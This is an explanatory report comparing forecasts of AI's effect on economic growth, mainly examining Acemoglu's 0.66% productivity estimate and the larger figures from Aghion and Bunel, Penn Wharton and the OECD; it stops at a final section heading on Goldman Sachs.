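# Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth, from minimal to explosive, and why economists' views are shifting

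## What the forecasts measure and how far apart they are

Artificial intelligence can add to economic growth by taking over work that people now do, by helping them do it faster, and perhaps by speeding up the research behind new technology. Economists, banks, official bodies and AI companies have been estimating this effect since 2023. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year.

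Princeton BCF (2026), from the university's finance centre, illustrates the same contrast with two forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, projects growth of 10 to 20% a year. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects AI to add about 0.5% over a decade. The gap is wider than it looks because Amodei's figure is a yearly rate and Acemoglu's is a ten-year total. Ten years of 10% growth would leave an economy 2.6 times its starting size. The gap comes partly from disagreement about AI and partly from forecasters measuring different things.

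### The quantities

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage rise after inflation. An economy that makes $30 trillion of goods and services one year and $30.6 trillion the next, at unchanged prices, has grown by 2%. GDP per person is a better guide to living standards, since a country's GDP can rise simply because its population does. Neither figure captures everything people might get from AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the economist Timothy Taylor, raises the possibility that gains in health will matter more for well-being than any effect AI has on growth.

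Labour productivity is output per hour of work. A bakery that goes from 10 loaves per hour of work to 14 has raised its labour productivity by 40%, whatever the reason. If it did this by buying a second oven, it added capital (machines, buildings, software and the like). If the bakers made the extra loaves with the same oven by organising their work better, the gain is in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

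Growth accounting splits GDP growth along these lines:

GDP growth = (labour share × growth of labour) + (capital share × growth of capital) + TFP growth

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is about 60% in the United States. The other 40% goes to the owners of capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's in-house institute, gives figures for an American economy without AI. The labour force grows by 0.33% a year and TFP by 1.0%. Capital grows at the same rate as output, 2.0%, as it does in an economy growing steadily. Labour then contributes 0.2 percentage points of growth (0.6 × 0.33), capital 0.8 (0.4 × 2.0) and TFP the remaining 1.0, which makes 2.0% in all. Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as the remainder, which includes any mistakes in counting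 hours or machines.

The size of AI's forecast effect depends on which of these measures is used. When TFP rises, new machines become more worthwhile, so firms buy more of them and output rises by more than TFP alone would account for. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, two economists whose 2024 estimate is on Cunningham's list, multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to get labour productivity gains. In the mildest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI leaves American TFP 0.7% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be and GDP 1.6% higher, and either figure could correctly be reported as AI's effect on the economy.

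The models behind the forecasts treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each a piece of work that a person or a machine can do, such as reviewing a contract. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task or input makes up for less of another. It is high for tea and coffee, because a café that runs short of one can sell more of the other, and low for a restaurant's cooks and waiters, because extra cooks do little to make up for a shortage of waiters. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 across tasks. At that value, if a task's price falls by 10% relative to other tasks, its use rises by only about 5% relative to theirs, so its share of total spending shrinks. They acknowledge that published estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, and the results depend heavily on its value.

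### Getting richer once, and growing faster for good

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as their example of an invention that raises productivity growth only while it spreads. Afterwards, people stay richer than they would have been, but growth returns to its earlier rate. Economists call this a level effect.

Most of the forecasts cover about ten years, so even a perfectly accurate one could leave open whether AI was raising output once or raising the growth rate permanently. If a technology lifts the output of an economy growing at 2% a year by 10% over ten years and then has no further effect, growth runs at about 3% for the decade and returns to 2%. After fifty years, the economy is still 10% larger than it would have been without the technology. If the technology instead raises growth from 2% to 3% permanently, the economy is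 also about 10% larger after ten years, but 63% larger after fifty.

Large promises of future wealth are also easier to judge when converted to annual growth rates. A country would need to grow 4.7% a year to become twice as rich in 15 years, and 16.6% a year to become ten times as rich. At 2% a year, it would be 35% richer after 15 years.

Some forecasts give AI's effect on the level of GDP and others give an annual growth rate, so the same number can mean very different things. Goldman Sachs economists wrote in 2023 that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7%, a level effect that comes to less than 0.7 percentage points a year over ten years. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, reports that the investment firm ARK Invest finds 7% annual growth plausible, which would nearly double the economy in ten years.

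### What economies have done before

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) starts from economists' most common benchmark, the growth of close to 2% a year in US income per person over the past 150 years. At that rate, incomes double every 35 years. Electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, the computer and the internet all arrived during this period without changing the long-run rate. This may mean that even very important technologies do not speed up growth. Jones, a Stanford economist, also raises the possibility that growth would have slowed without them. In that case, AI could be as important as electricity and growth could still be 2%, because it would have been lower without AI. Forecasts that state AI's effect as a gain over an economy without AI therefore depend on an assumption about how fast that economy would grow, usually about 2% a year.

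Short periods of faster growth are not rare. Korinek and colleagues note that American GDP grew by 4.7% in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites the years after the Second World War as a precedent for growth of around 3.5%. A rebound from a slump can also produce a high figure for a year. In August 2026, the economist Ben Moll and others bet on whether growth in US GDP per person would reach 15% within a single year. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they agreed to measure growth from the previous peak, which keeps a rebound from deciding the bet.

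Poorer countries have grown much faster while catching up with richer ones. Japan, South Korea and China each had long periods in which output doubled about every decade, and their growth passed 10% in many single years. But they were adopting technology and methods that already existed elsewhere. The United States would need new inventions, made by people or machines, to grow that fast. Catch-up growth therefore shows that an economy can physically expand at such rates, but it is weaker evidence about whether a leading economy will.

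The long-run growth of world output looks much less like a straight line. Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* quotes figures from *The Economist* showing that world output grew by 0.1% a year before 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820, 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and 2.8% on average in the twentieth. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher associated with the forecasting group Epoch AI, argues from this longer record in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that acceleration is something of a historical norm. These figures are for total output, so population growth accounts for part of the rise. Still, it matters a lot whether one treats the last 150 years in America or the last 2,000 in the world as normal, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

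Ordinary forecasters expect US growth to stay close to its recent rate. Karger and colleagues put the typical projection from government agencies and private forecasters at 2.0% GDP growth in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. *AI's phony war?*, from Faster, Please!, reports that even Goldman Sachs, about the most optimistic of the big banks, expects only slightly more than 2%.

### The range

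The table below runs roughly from the smallest effect to the largest. Most of the first five rows come from Cunningham's list. They cover Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs, Aghion and Bunel, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania) and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries). The survey row comes from Karger and colleagues, who asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. Moll and Imas (2026) give their own baseline in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti simulate one economy in which AI continues the past pace of automation, and another in which every kind of machine improves as fast as computer chips have. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the case for "explosive" growth, about ten times today's rate.

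| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024–25 | 10 years | US TFP, total gain | at most 0.66% (0.71% in the working paper) |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2025 | to 2035 | US productivity and GDP, total gain | 1.5% |
| OECD | 2024 | 10 years | US TFP growth, extra per year | 0.25–0.6 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | 10 years | productivity growth, extra per year | 0.68–1.3 points |
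| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | 10 years after wide adoption | US labour productivity growth, extra per year | about 1.5 points |
| Karger and colleagues | 2026 | 2030; 2050 | US GDP growth, survey medians | 2.5% by 2030; around 4% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
| Moll and Imas | 2026 | 10–15 years | GDP growth, advanced economies | 4–5% |
| Jones and Tonetti, in slides by Jones | 2026 | decades | growth of US income per person, points along simulated paths | 2.3–3.0% at the past pace of automation; 4.7–13.0% at the pace of computer chips |
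| Korinek and colleagues | 2026 | 2030 | US GDP growth, three scenarios | 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | by 2100 | economic growth, if AI can replace human labour broadly | about ten times today's rate, at roughly even odds |

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) study how automating research could make growth accelerate explosively, a feedback that the Anthropic scenarios largely leave out. Their model belongs at the bottom of this list, though it does not give a single growth rate to compare with the others.

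The rows need converting before they can be compared, because the first two are totals for about a decade, the next three are additions to annual growth, and the rest are whole growth rates that include ordinary growth. The survey median of 2.5% is only half a point above the usual medium-run baseline, which puts it closer to the OECD's figure than to Moll and Imas's. Acemoglu's 0.66% comes to about 0.07 points of TFP growth a year, or 0.1 points of labour productivity growth with Aghion and Bunel's multiplier. Goldman's figure is about 23 times Acemoglu's before that adjustment and about 15 times after it, so the choice of measure explains some of the gap, but not most of it.

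The entries also differ in how far their authors endorse them as predictions. Acemoglu's figure is an upper bound on what he considers realistic. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. The 30-point entry on Cunningham's list comes from running GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, with its default settings. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not personally expect U.S. growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

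The forecasts also differ in how capable they assume AI will be. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI affects 4.6% of all tasks within ten years. In *Don't Believe the AI Hype*, he defends this narrow scope by arguing that most effects over a decade must come from existing technologies and improvements to them. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI affects 30% of tasks by 2030, and Erdil and Besiroglu assume systems that can substitute for human workers almost everywhere. An economist could accept all three calculations and still doubt that the more capable systems will arrive on time.

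That cannot be the whole explanation, because forecasters also disagree when they assume similar amounts of automation. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that in GATE, growth may pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, which Taylor cites, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the inputs to production, and GDP ends up 19% higher. That is a one-time gain, whereas GATE's economy could grow by more than that in a single year with less of the work automated.

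## Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% productivity gain in ten years

Acemoglu's estimate is the smallest in the table above, and it is easy to check because it is the product of four numbers. When he wrote, Goldman Sachs had already published its much larger forecast, and the consultancy McKinsey had suggested that AI and other automation could add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points to annual growth in rich countries. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) asked whether effects of that size were plausible. His framework requires a forecaster who expects a large gain to specify how much of the economy's work AI will make cheaper, and by how much. Using figures from the studies then available, he estimated that TFP would rise by at most 0.66% over ten years. The paper appeared in the 2025 volume of *Economic Policy*.

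### Hulten's theorem

The calculation uses a version of a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a household spends 5% of its budget on coffee and the price of coffee falls by 20%. The household can buy everything it bought before and have 1% of its budget left over (5% × 20%). Hulten showed that much the same arithmetic works for a whole economy. When a task becomes cheaper to carry out, TFP rises by the task's share of GDP multiplied by the cost saving. The gains from different tasks add up, so the effect of AI is:

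TFP gain = share of GDP in the tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

This means economists don't need to know how the parts of the economy fit together, because a task's share of spending already reflects how much the rest of the economy depends on it, at least under three conditions.

The formula is accurate only for small changes. After a large fall in price, people use more of whatever has become cheap, so its old share of spending no longer measures its importance. If tasks that make up a fifth of all costs became 90% cheaper, the formula would put the saving at 18%. The saving is about 25% after allowing for substitution between tasks, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 as in the Anthropic scenarios. But the same correction only raises Acemoglu's result from 0.66% to 0.69%, so his estimate is low because of his low inputs rather than the formula's inexactness.

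Markets also have to be efficient, meaning that prices reflect costs and moving workers and machines between firms can't raise total output. Real economies fall short of this. The total gain could be larger than the formula implies if AI helps well-run firms take business from badly run ones, or smaller if AI strengthens firms that already charge far more than their costs.

Finally, a gain counts only if it lowers the cost of something the economy already does. A drug that nobody has invented yet is left out because it has no share of GDP to use in the calculation. Much of the argument between Acemoglu and his critics is about how much this condition excludes.

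### The four numbers

The calculation is:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

The 20% is the share of American work made up of exposed tasks, which AI could in principle do or speed up. Acemoglu took it from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated how much of each task AI could perform. He turned their ratings into a score for each occupation and weighted the occupations by their share of the national wage bill. The ratings he used are judgements that the researchers made with help from GPT-4, itself a language model. They don't separate tasks that AI would take over from tasks where it would help a worker. They also don't include dates or cost savings, so he needed the other studies.

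The 23% is the share of exposed tasks for which AI would be worth paying for within ten years. It comes from a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. This is probably the least secure of the four numbers, because Acemoglu applies a result about vision to AI of every kind. A factory may have to pay for a vision system fitted to a single inspection job, while an office can use one language model subscription for dozens of tasks. The profitable share could easily be higher for office work than for visual inspection.

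The 27% is the average saving in labour costs from two 2023 studies. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on short writing tasks by 40%. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 14%. The midpoint is a reasonable guess, but two results so far apart are weak evidence about the average task in the economy. Acemoglu left a third study, by Sida Peng and colleagues, out of his main calculation because he thought the larger gains it found among programmers were less likely to apply broadly. Including that study, or assuming that AI chips keep getting cheaper, raises his estimate to around 0.9%.

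The 53.5% converts savings on labour into savings on the whole task. If a company spends $100 on answering customers' letters, and $53.50 of that is wages, a 27% saving on wages comes to about $14.40. The company still pays for the office and the computers. The 53.5% comes from ordinary industry statistics and is the most reliable of the four numbers.

The first two numbers multiply to 4.6%, the share of work that AI changes within the decade. The last two multiply to 14.4%, the saving on that work. The table shows how the result changes when one or two inputs change and the others stay the same.

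| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.66% |
| Labour saving of 14%, as among support agents | 0.34% |
| Labour saving of 40%, as in the writing experiment | 0.98% |
| Half of exposed tasks are profitable to automate | 1.4% |
| All exposed tasks are profitable to automate | 2.9% |
| AI does the affected 4.6% of work at no cost | 2.5% |
| AI does all the exposed work at no cost | 10.7% |

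The middle rows vary so widely that the second decimal place of 0.66% means very little. The last row matters more for the wider debate. Even if AI did all the exposed tasks, which make up a fifth of all work, at no cost, the formula would give a gain of about one percentage point a year for ten years. Substitution towards the cheaper tasks would raise this somewhat. But annual growth of 10% or 20% would require AI to do far more of the economy's work, or to bring gains that the formula doesn't count, because larger savings on the same tasks wouldn't be enough.

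### Hard tasks, investment and GDP

Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66% may be too high, because researchers have measured AI's benefits on tasks that are unusually easy for it to learn. These tasks, such as resetting a locked account, have a clear measure of success, so a system can check whether it did well. He expects smaller gains on harder tasks, where the right decision depends on many details of the situation and there is no objective score to learn from. For example, to decide how to treat a patient with several interacting illnesses, a system would have to learn mostly by copying people who do similar work.

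Acemoglu classifies at most 73% of exposed tasks as easy and assumes that AI saves only a quarter as much on the rest. This reduces the average gain to 0.73 + (0.27 × 0.25), or about 80% of its earlier value, and lowers the estimate from 0.66% to 0.53%. He describes these assumptions as speculative, and the one-quarter figure in particular is not based on any measurement. Still, the adjustment lowers the estimate by only 0.13 percentage points, less than the effect of choosing one of the two productivity studies over the other.

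Acemoglu's estimates of the ten-year GDP gain range from about 0.9% to about 1.6%. They include the investment that higher productivity brings. By the growth-accounting formula in the previous section, if capital grows as fast as output and labour's share of income is 60%, a TFP gain of 0.66% raises GDP by roughly 0.66 ÷ 0.6, or 1.1%. Acemoglu's own figure, with capital rising in proportion to TFP, is 0.93% to 1.16%. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation technologies, the gain is 1.4% to 1.56%. With the hard-task adjustment, it is at most 0.90%.

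He prefers to start by assuming lighter investment because companies that use AI don't seem to need much new equipment, beyond what developers spend on building and training the models. He also points out that the extra GDP from investment is not extra welfare, because people have to give up some consumption to pay for the machines. Within the limits of the model, the TFP figure is therefore the better guide to how much better off AI will make the country.

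### New tasks that lower welfare

GDP can also rise while people become worse off. Acemoglu lists deepfakes, misleading advertisements, addictive social media and computer attacks among the new activities that AI makes possible. Spending on defence against computer attacks counts towards GDP, although people would be better off without either the attacks or the defences.

He tries to put a number on this using a study of Instagram and TikTok by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. Participants would pay to keep using the platforms while others used them, but would have preferred that nobody did. In Acemoglu's reading, the platforms bring in about $53 per user a month and do $19 of harm. He supposes that AI adds 2% to GDP through similar activities. If the ratio of harm to money brought in is the same, welfare falls by 2% × 19/53, or 0.72%.

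*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect AI's harms to resemble those of social media, or to expect harmful new tasks to outweigh useful ones. The point seems fair. Two apps that people feel trapped into using are a narrow basis for a claim about a general-purpose technology, and Acemoglu himself calls the exercise very speculative. The post also acknowledges that he leaves new tasks, good and bad, out of his final productivity figures, so the passage doesn't affect the 0.66% estimate. The example shows only that a rise in measured GDP doesn't necessarily mean a technology has made people better off.

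### What the critics say is missing

The complaint about new tasks is stronger when it concerns useful ones. In Acemoglu's framework, AI can raise productivity by taking over tasks, helping workers with tasks they keep, improving on machines that already do a task, or creating new tasks. His estimate covers only the first two. He leaves out improvements to existing automation because the work exposed to generative AI is different from the work that robots and earlier software took over. That is a reason to expect the effect to be small, but it is less convincing for software, where new AI can replace older programs.

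He acknowledges in the paper that the fourth, new tasks, could raise productivity more than the effects he counts, and that larger gains probably depend on them. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he says nobody yet knows where the new tasks for people will come from, or which applications will change how people work. This is a good reason not to invent a number, but leaving an unknown benefit out of the sum has the same effect as setting it to zero. The 0.66% is therefore an upper limit only on the savings he set out to measure, not on everything AI might do.

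The other large omission is faster science. Acemoglu mentions AI's advances in predicting protein structures and finding new crystals, and accepts that AI could have revolutionary effects by changing how research works. He leaves these effects out because he considers such large-scale advances unlikely within ten years, but he gives no calculation to support that judgement. If discoveries came much faster, they would affect tasks throughout the economy, including ones that AI never touches directly, and the 20% would no longer be a useful limit.

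Critics also object that the estimate fixes AI's abilities near their 2023 level, which is only partly right. Acemoglu says the exposure ratings behind the 20% allow for expected improvements in AI, including computer vision and software built on language models. But the 27% labour-cost saving reflects only early language-model tools, which helped the writers and support agents in the two studies with a task and left them in charge of it. A system that completes the task alone could save most of the labour cost. On the 4.6% of work that he expects AI to affect, that would raise the TFP gain from 0.66% to as much as 2.5%.

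In the other direction, he argues that experiments tend to overstate AI's benefits, because researchers choose tasks with a clear beginning and end, and a company's work is seldom divided so clearly. Both objections to the 27% figure can be true, since the experiments could have used worse tools than today's and easier tasks than most. The original calculation doesn't show which error is larger, and there was no way to find out in 2024.

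### The 2026 restatement

In his essay *Will AI replace workers? Not if we build it right* (2026), Acemoglu still expects AI to replace no more than 5% of the work people do within ten years of his original forecast, and to add about 1.5% to GDP. Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon* quotes him calling the 5% "no more than a guesstimate". The essay appeared in *People & Technology*, the first issue of Microsoft AI's magazine The Humanist Review. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 carries a translation, *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026).

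The 5% is the old 4.6% rounded, but Acemoglu now explains it differently. In the 2026 essay, the 20% is simple office and cognitive work that AI should be able to automate by the end of the 2020s. He expects about a quarter of it to be automated within ten years, based on how electricity, computers and earlier computer vision spread. In the 2024 paper, the corresponding 23% was the share of exposed tasks on which AI would pay for itself. Cheaper models would weaken the 2024 argument but leave the 2026 one mostly intact, because AI could become profitable for nearly all the exposed work and still spread slowly while firms reorganise.

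In a June 2026 interview with *Fortune* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu put the TFP gain at roughly 0.55%, the share of tasks profitably automated at about 5%, and the GDP increase at 1% or 1.5%. These figures are consistent only if "replacing" work means saving a modest part of the cost of each task, as AI did in the 2023 studies. If AI took over 5% of all work at negligible cost, the formula would give a TFP gain of 5% × 53.5%, or about 2.7%, several times his estimate. The GDP gain should then also be larger than 1.5%.

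In the essay, Acemoglu acknowledges that models have improved much faster than he and many others expected. According to Inc. Russia, he still thinks the forecast is holding up so far, because few applications have appeared that companies can easily adopt and that transform production. He expects AI to take longer to do harder office work, which needs judgement and social skills, and physical work, which needs better robots. He also doubts that the public would accept AI in full control of air traffic, mental health care or companies.

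His main example of a good technology that disappointed is speech recognition. He has dictated to the program Dragon since 1997, when a repetitive strain injury affected both his arms. Dragon was already about 95% accurate and improving quickly. In 2000, a Belgian company bought Dragon's maker and went bankrupt within months. A later owner turned towards medical and business customers, and by his account speech recognition on personal computers is now only slightly better than it was in 2000. This is rather thin evidence about AI, since it describes the misfortunes of one product and a great many companies are now building AI into theirs. His other lesson from Dragon is more persuasive. A program that gets 99% of words right can still reverse the meaning of a sentence, so its user has to reread every message. This kind of checking can use up much of the time saved when AI does a task almost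 well enough.

It is harder to say how far his view of the technology itself has moved. According to Bug's *Nobelovac upozorava*, a Croatian report on a podcast interview, he agrees that AI agents, which carry out whole sequences of work, are advancing faster than expected but still lack reliability, judgement and an understanding of the real world. In an October 2026 debate that the economist Joshua Gans collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu says there is "no doubt" that current models have impressive capabilities. He has not published new inputs for the formula in response. A model that is much better than expected should raise at least one of them, either the share of tasks worth automating or the saving on each. He could keep the total unchanged only if adoption has been slower than he first assumed, which seems to be his position in the essay.

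He also thinks the outcome depends on what companies choose to build. In the essay, he argues that AI designed to make workers more capable, such as a tool that predicts which pupils will struggle and leaves the teaching to the teacher, would probably raise productivity more than the pursuit of full automation. So the 1.5% is partly a forecast of the industry's direction, and he would presumably raise it if developers changed course. Mint's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's views on AI need to be debated* defends him against an article in *The Economist* that, according to Mint, accused him of underestimating AI's economic benefits. Mint describes the dispute as being as much about his policy proposals as about his calculations.

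The forecast will be difficult to test for some years. A gain of 1.5% over a decade is about 0.15 percentage points a year, which is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in GDP growth. Acemoglu notes that AI has not yet shown up in the productivity statistics. This is consistent with his estimate, but also with the early years of a much larger effect that is slow to arrive. A sustained rise in productivity growth of at least one percentage point that economists could trace to AI would be strong evidence against his estimate.

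## Larger estimates from the same formula, and what banks and official bodies expect

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a gain ten times as large as his:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8%

Over ten years, that comes to 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, compared with Acemoglu's 0.07. Both papers date from 2024 and draw on many of the same studies, so the authors mostly disagree about which results to trust and how far ahead to project them. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows the two lists of inputs side by side. The table below swaps the inputs one at a time, in both directions.

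| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's 0.66% with only this input raised | Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% with only this input lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Share of exposed work worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 0.98% | 4.6% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.71% | 6.4% |

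Raising each of the four inputs separately adds a total of only 2.5 percentage points to Acemoglu's estimate, while the full gap is 6.2 points. The other 3.7 points arise because each larger input also increases the effect of the others. In proportional terms, the exposed share accounts for nearly half of the tenfold difference, the profitable share for a third and the labour saving for about a sixth. Aghion and Bunel kept the 57% in the last row from Acemoglu's working paper, so that difference isn't really a disagreement.

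### The disputed inputs

The 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, who based their estimate on the abilities that jobs require. Eloundou and colleagues and Gmyrek and colleagues rated tasks directly and put exposure at 19.9% and 18.5%, respectively. The ability-based method can give a job a high score even if AI could do little of it. For example, a judge depends on reading and reasoning, which language models do well, but a court might hand over few of the judge's tasks. So 60% looks too high as a share of work that AI could do or speed up.

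*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) uses the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues as Acemoglu, but gets 40% where he got 20%. The ratings sort tasks into five grades by how much of the task AI could do: none, under 50%, 50 to 90%, 90 to 99%, or all of it. Eloundou and colleagues gave these grades scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half of the task, so he left out the whole 50-to-90% grade and counted the 90-to-99% grade at 75%. Arnon counts these grades at 70% and 95%, roughly the midpoints of their ranges, which is closer to how Eloundou and colleagues defined them. This correction alone would double Acemoglu's productivity estimate to 1.3%.

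Aghion and Bunel object that Acemoglu's 23% for the profitable share reflects the cost of computer vision at one moment, while his forecast covers ten years. Svanberg and colleagues, whose study produced the 23%, also projected how the share would change if costs fell by 10%, 20% or 50% a year. Aghion and Bunel use an estimate that computing costs have been falling by 22% a year, which would raise the share to around 50% after a decade. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80%.

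They are surely right that a ten-year forecast should allow for falling prices. But computing is only part of what a company pays for when it automates a task, and the 50% figure is still a result about vision systems. Cheap computing also does not make a company reorganise, which is the obstacle Acemoglu stressed in 2026.

Aghion and Bunel put the labour saving at 40%, the average of three studies, where Acemoglu averaged two and got 27%. They include a study he left out, in which programmers worked 56% faster with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. For customer-support agents, they use a gain of about 25%, the level where it settled after a few months, instead of Acemoglu's 14%. Later evidence is closer to Acemoglu's figure. Arnon lists seven studies with an average gain of around 25%. In one of them, Cui and colleagues found that software developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks,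 less than half the effect in the earlier Copilot study, which tested a single, narrowly defined exercise.

So neither set of inputs is clearly better. Combining Arnon's figures for exposure and labour savings with Aghion and Bunel's figures for the other two inputs gives a TFP gain of about 2.9% over ten years (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.57). That is more than four times Acemoglu's estimate and less than half of Aghion and Bunel's.

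Aghion and Bunel do not claim much precision. The formula gives 0.07 points a year with the lowest value they consider reasonable for each input, and 1.24 with the highest. They call 0.68 their median estimate, but it is the product of four chosen values, not the middle of a calculated probability distribution.

### The comparison with electricity and computers

Aghion and Bunel base their second estimate on how earlier technologies affected labour productivity, rather than on tasks. In Europe, productivity grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, when electricity was transforming factories. In the United States, it grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% from 1996 to 2007, as computers and the internet spread. Aghion and Bunel expect AI to raise annual productivity growth by a similar amount, between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points, for a decade.

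The formula's estimate of 0.68 points is closer to the historical figures than it first appears, because it measures TFP growth and they measure labour productivity growth. OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) put Aghion and Bunel's estimate at about one point of labour productivity growth a year, which falls between the two historical figures. Aghion later put the gain at about 0.7 points a year for a decade, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

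The comparison is less helpful on timing. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity because factories at first kept the layout of a water mill, with machines lined up along a central shaft. The gains came once each machine had its own small motor and managers could arrange the floor to suit the work. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that AI's gains should arrive in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s. Aghion and Bunel also chose two technologies that did raise productivity growth, which makes a favourable answer likely.

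After both booms, productivity growth fell below its pre-boom rate, to 1.4% a year in Europe in 1933–38 and 1.0% in the United States in 2008–17. Aghion and Bunel partly blame the American slowdown on the growth of the largest technology companies, which discouraged new competitors. They worry that the same problem could arise sooner with AI, since a few large firms already dominate the supply of data and computing power.

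### Adding adoption and industries

A ten-year total doesn't show when the gain comes. Arnon's forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model adds a fifth number to Acemoglu's formula, the share of profitable uses that companies have taken up by each date. He bases it on how earlier technologies spread, such as the commercial internet and cloud computing. Ten years after the first mass-market product, between 40% and 50% of workers were using major technologies of this kind, and adoption slowed sharply after that. Generative AI started somewhat faster, with 26% of American workers using it on the job in the second half of 2024.

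Arnon keeps Acemoglu's 23% for the profitable share, so AI at first affects just under 10% of GDP. He expects this to reach around 15% over two decades, as more tasks become worth automating and the most exposed industries grow faster than the rest. He also assumes the average labour saving rises from 25% to 40%. On these assumptions, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to annual TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030, peaking at about 0.2 in 2032. The contribution then falls to around 0.1 by the end of the 2030s and eventually to less than 0.04.

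In Arnon's forecast, TFP and GDP are 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Applying the same percentages to both probably makes the GDP figures too low, because higher TFP normally leads companies to invest more. The forecast also leaves out new products, changes in quality and any effect of AI on research. If Arnon also counts tasks that AI could do less than half of, the gain by 2075 rises only to 4.4%.

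In *Miracle or Myth?*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) do the calculation sector by sector, estimating AI's gains in each from the savings on individual tasks, the sector's exposure and the likely rate of adoption. They then feed these gains into a model of the whole economy in which sectors buy from one another, so that cheaper accounting, for example, lowers costs for a furniture maker that has no use for AI itself.

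For small changes, they could skip this second step under Hulten's theorem. The step matters when the gains are large and uneven, because people then change what they buy. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper but leaves haircuts as they were, haircuts may take up more of household spending, and the economy's average productivity will grow more slowly than one would expect from the gains in law. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

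The first version of the model gave 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. A late 2025 version raised the TFP range to 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to its abstract as reproduced on a Japanese economics blog. The latest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 American industries and keeps the upper figure of 0.9. Gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in industries that rely on manual work. At the top of the range, TFP would be about 9% higher after ten years, so the OECD economists now allow for a larger gain than Aghion and Bunel's central estimate.

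Industry models can also estimate how the gains differ between countries. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in highly exposed economies such as the United States and Britain, depending on how fast companies adopt it. The gains are up to 50% smaller in several other G7 countries, because finance and information technology make up less of their economies and the model assumes that their companies adopt AI more slowly.

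### Goldman Sachs's headline figure and its actual forecast

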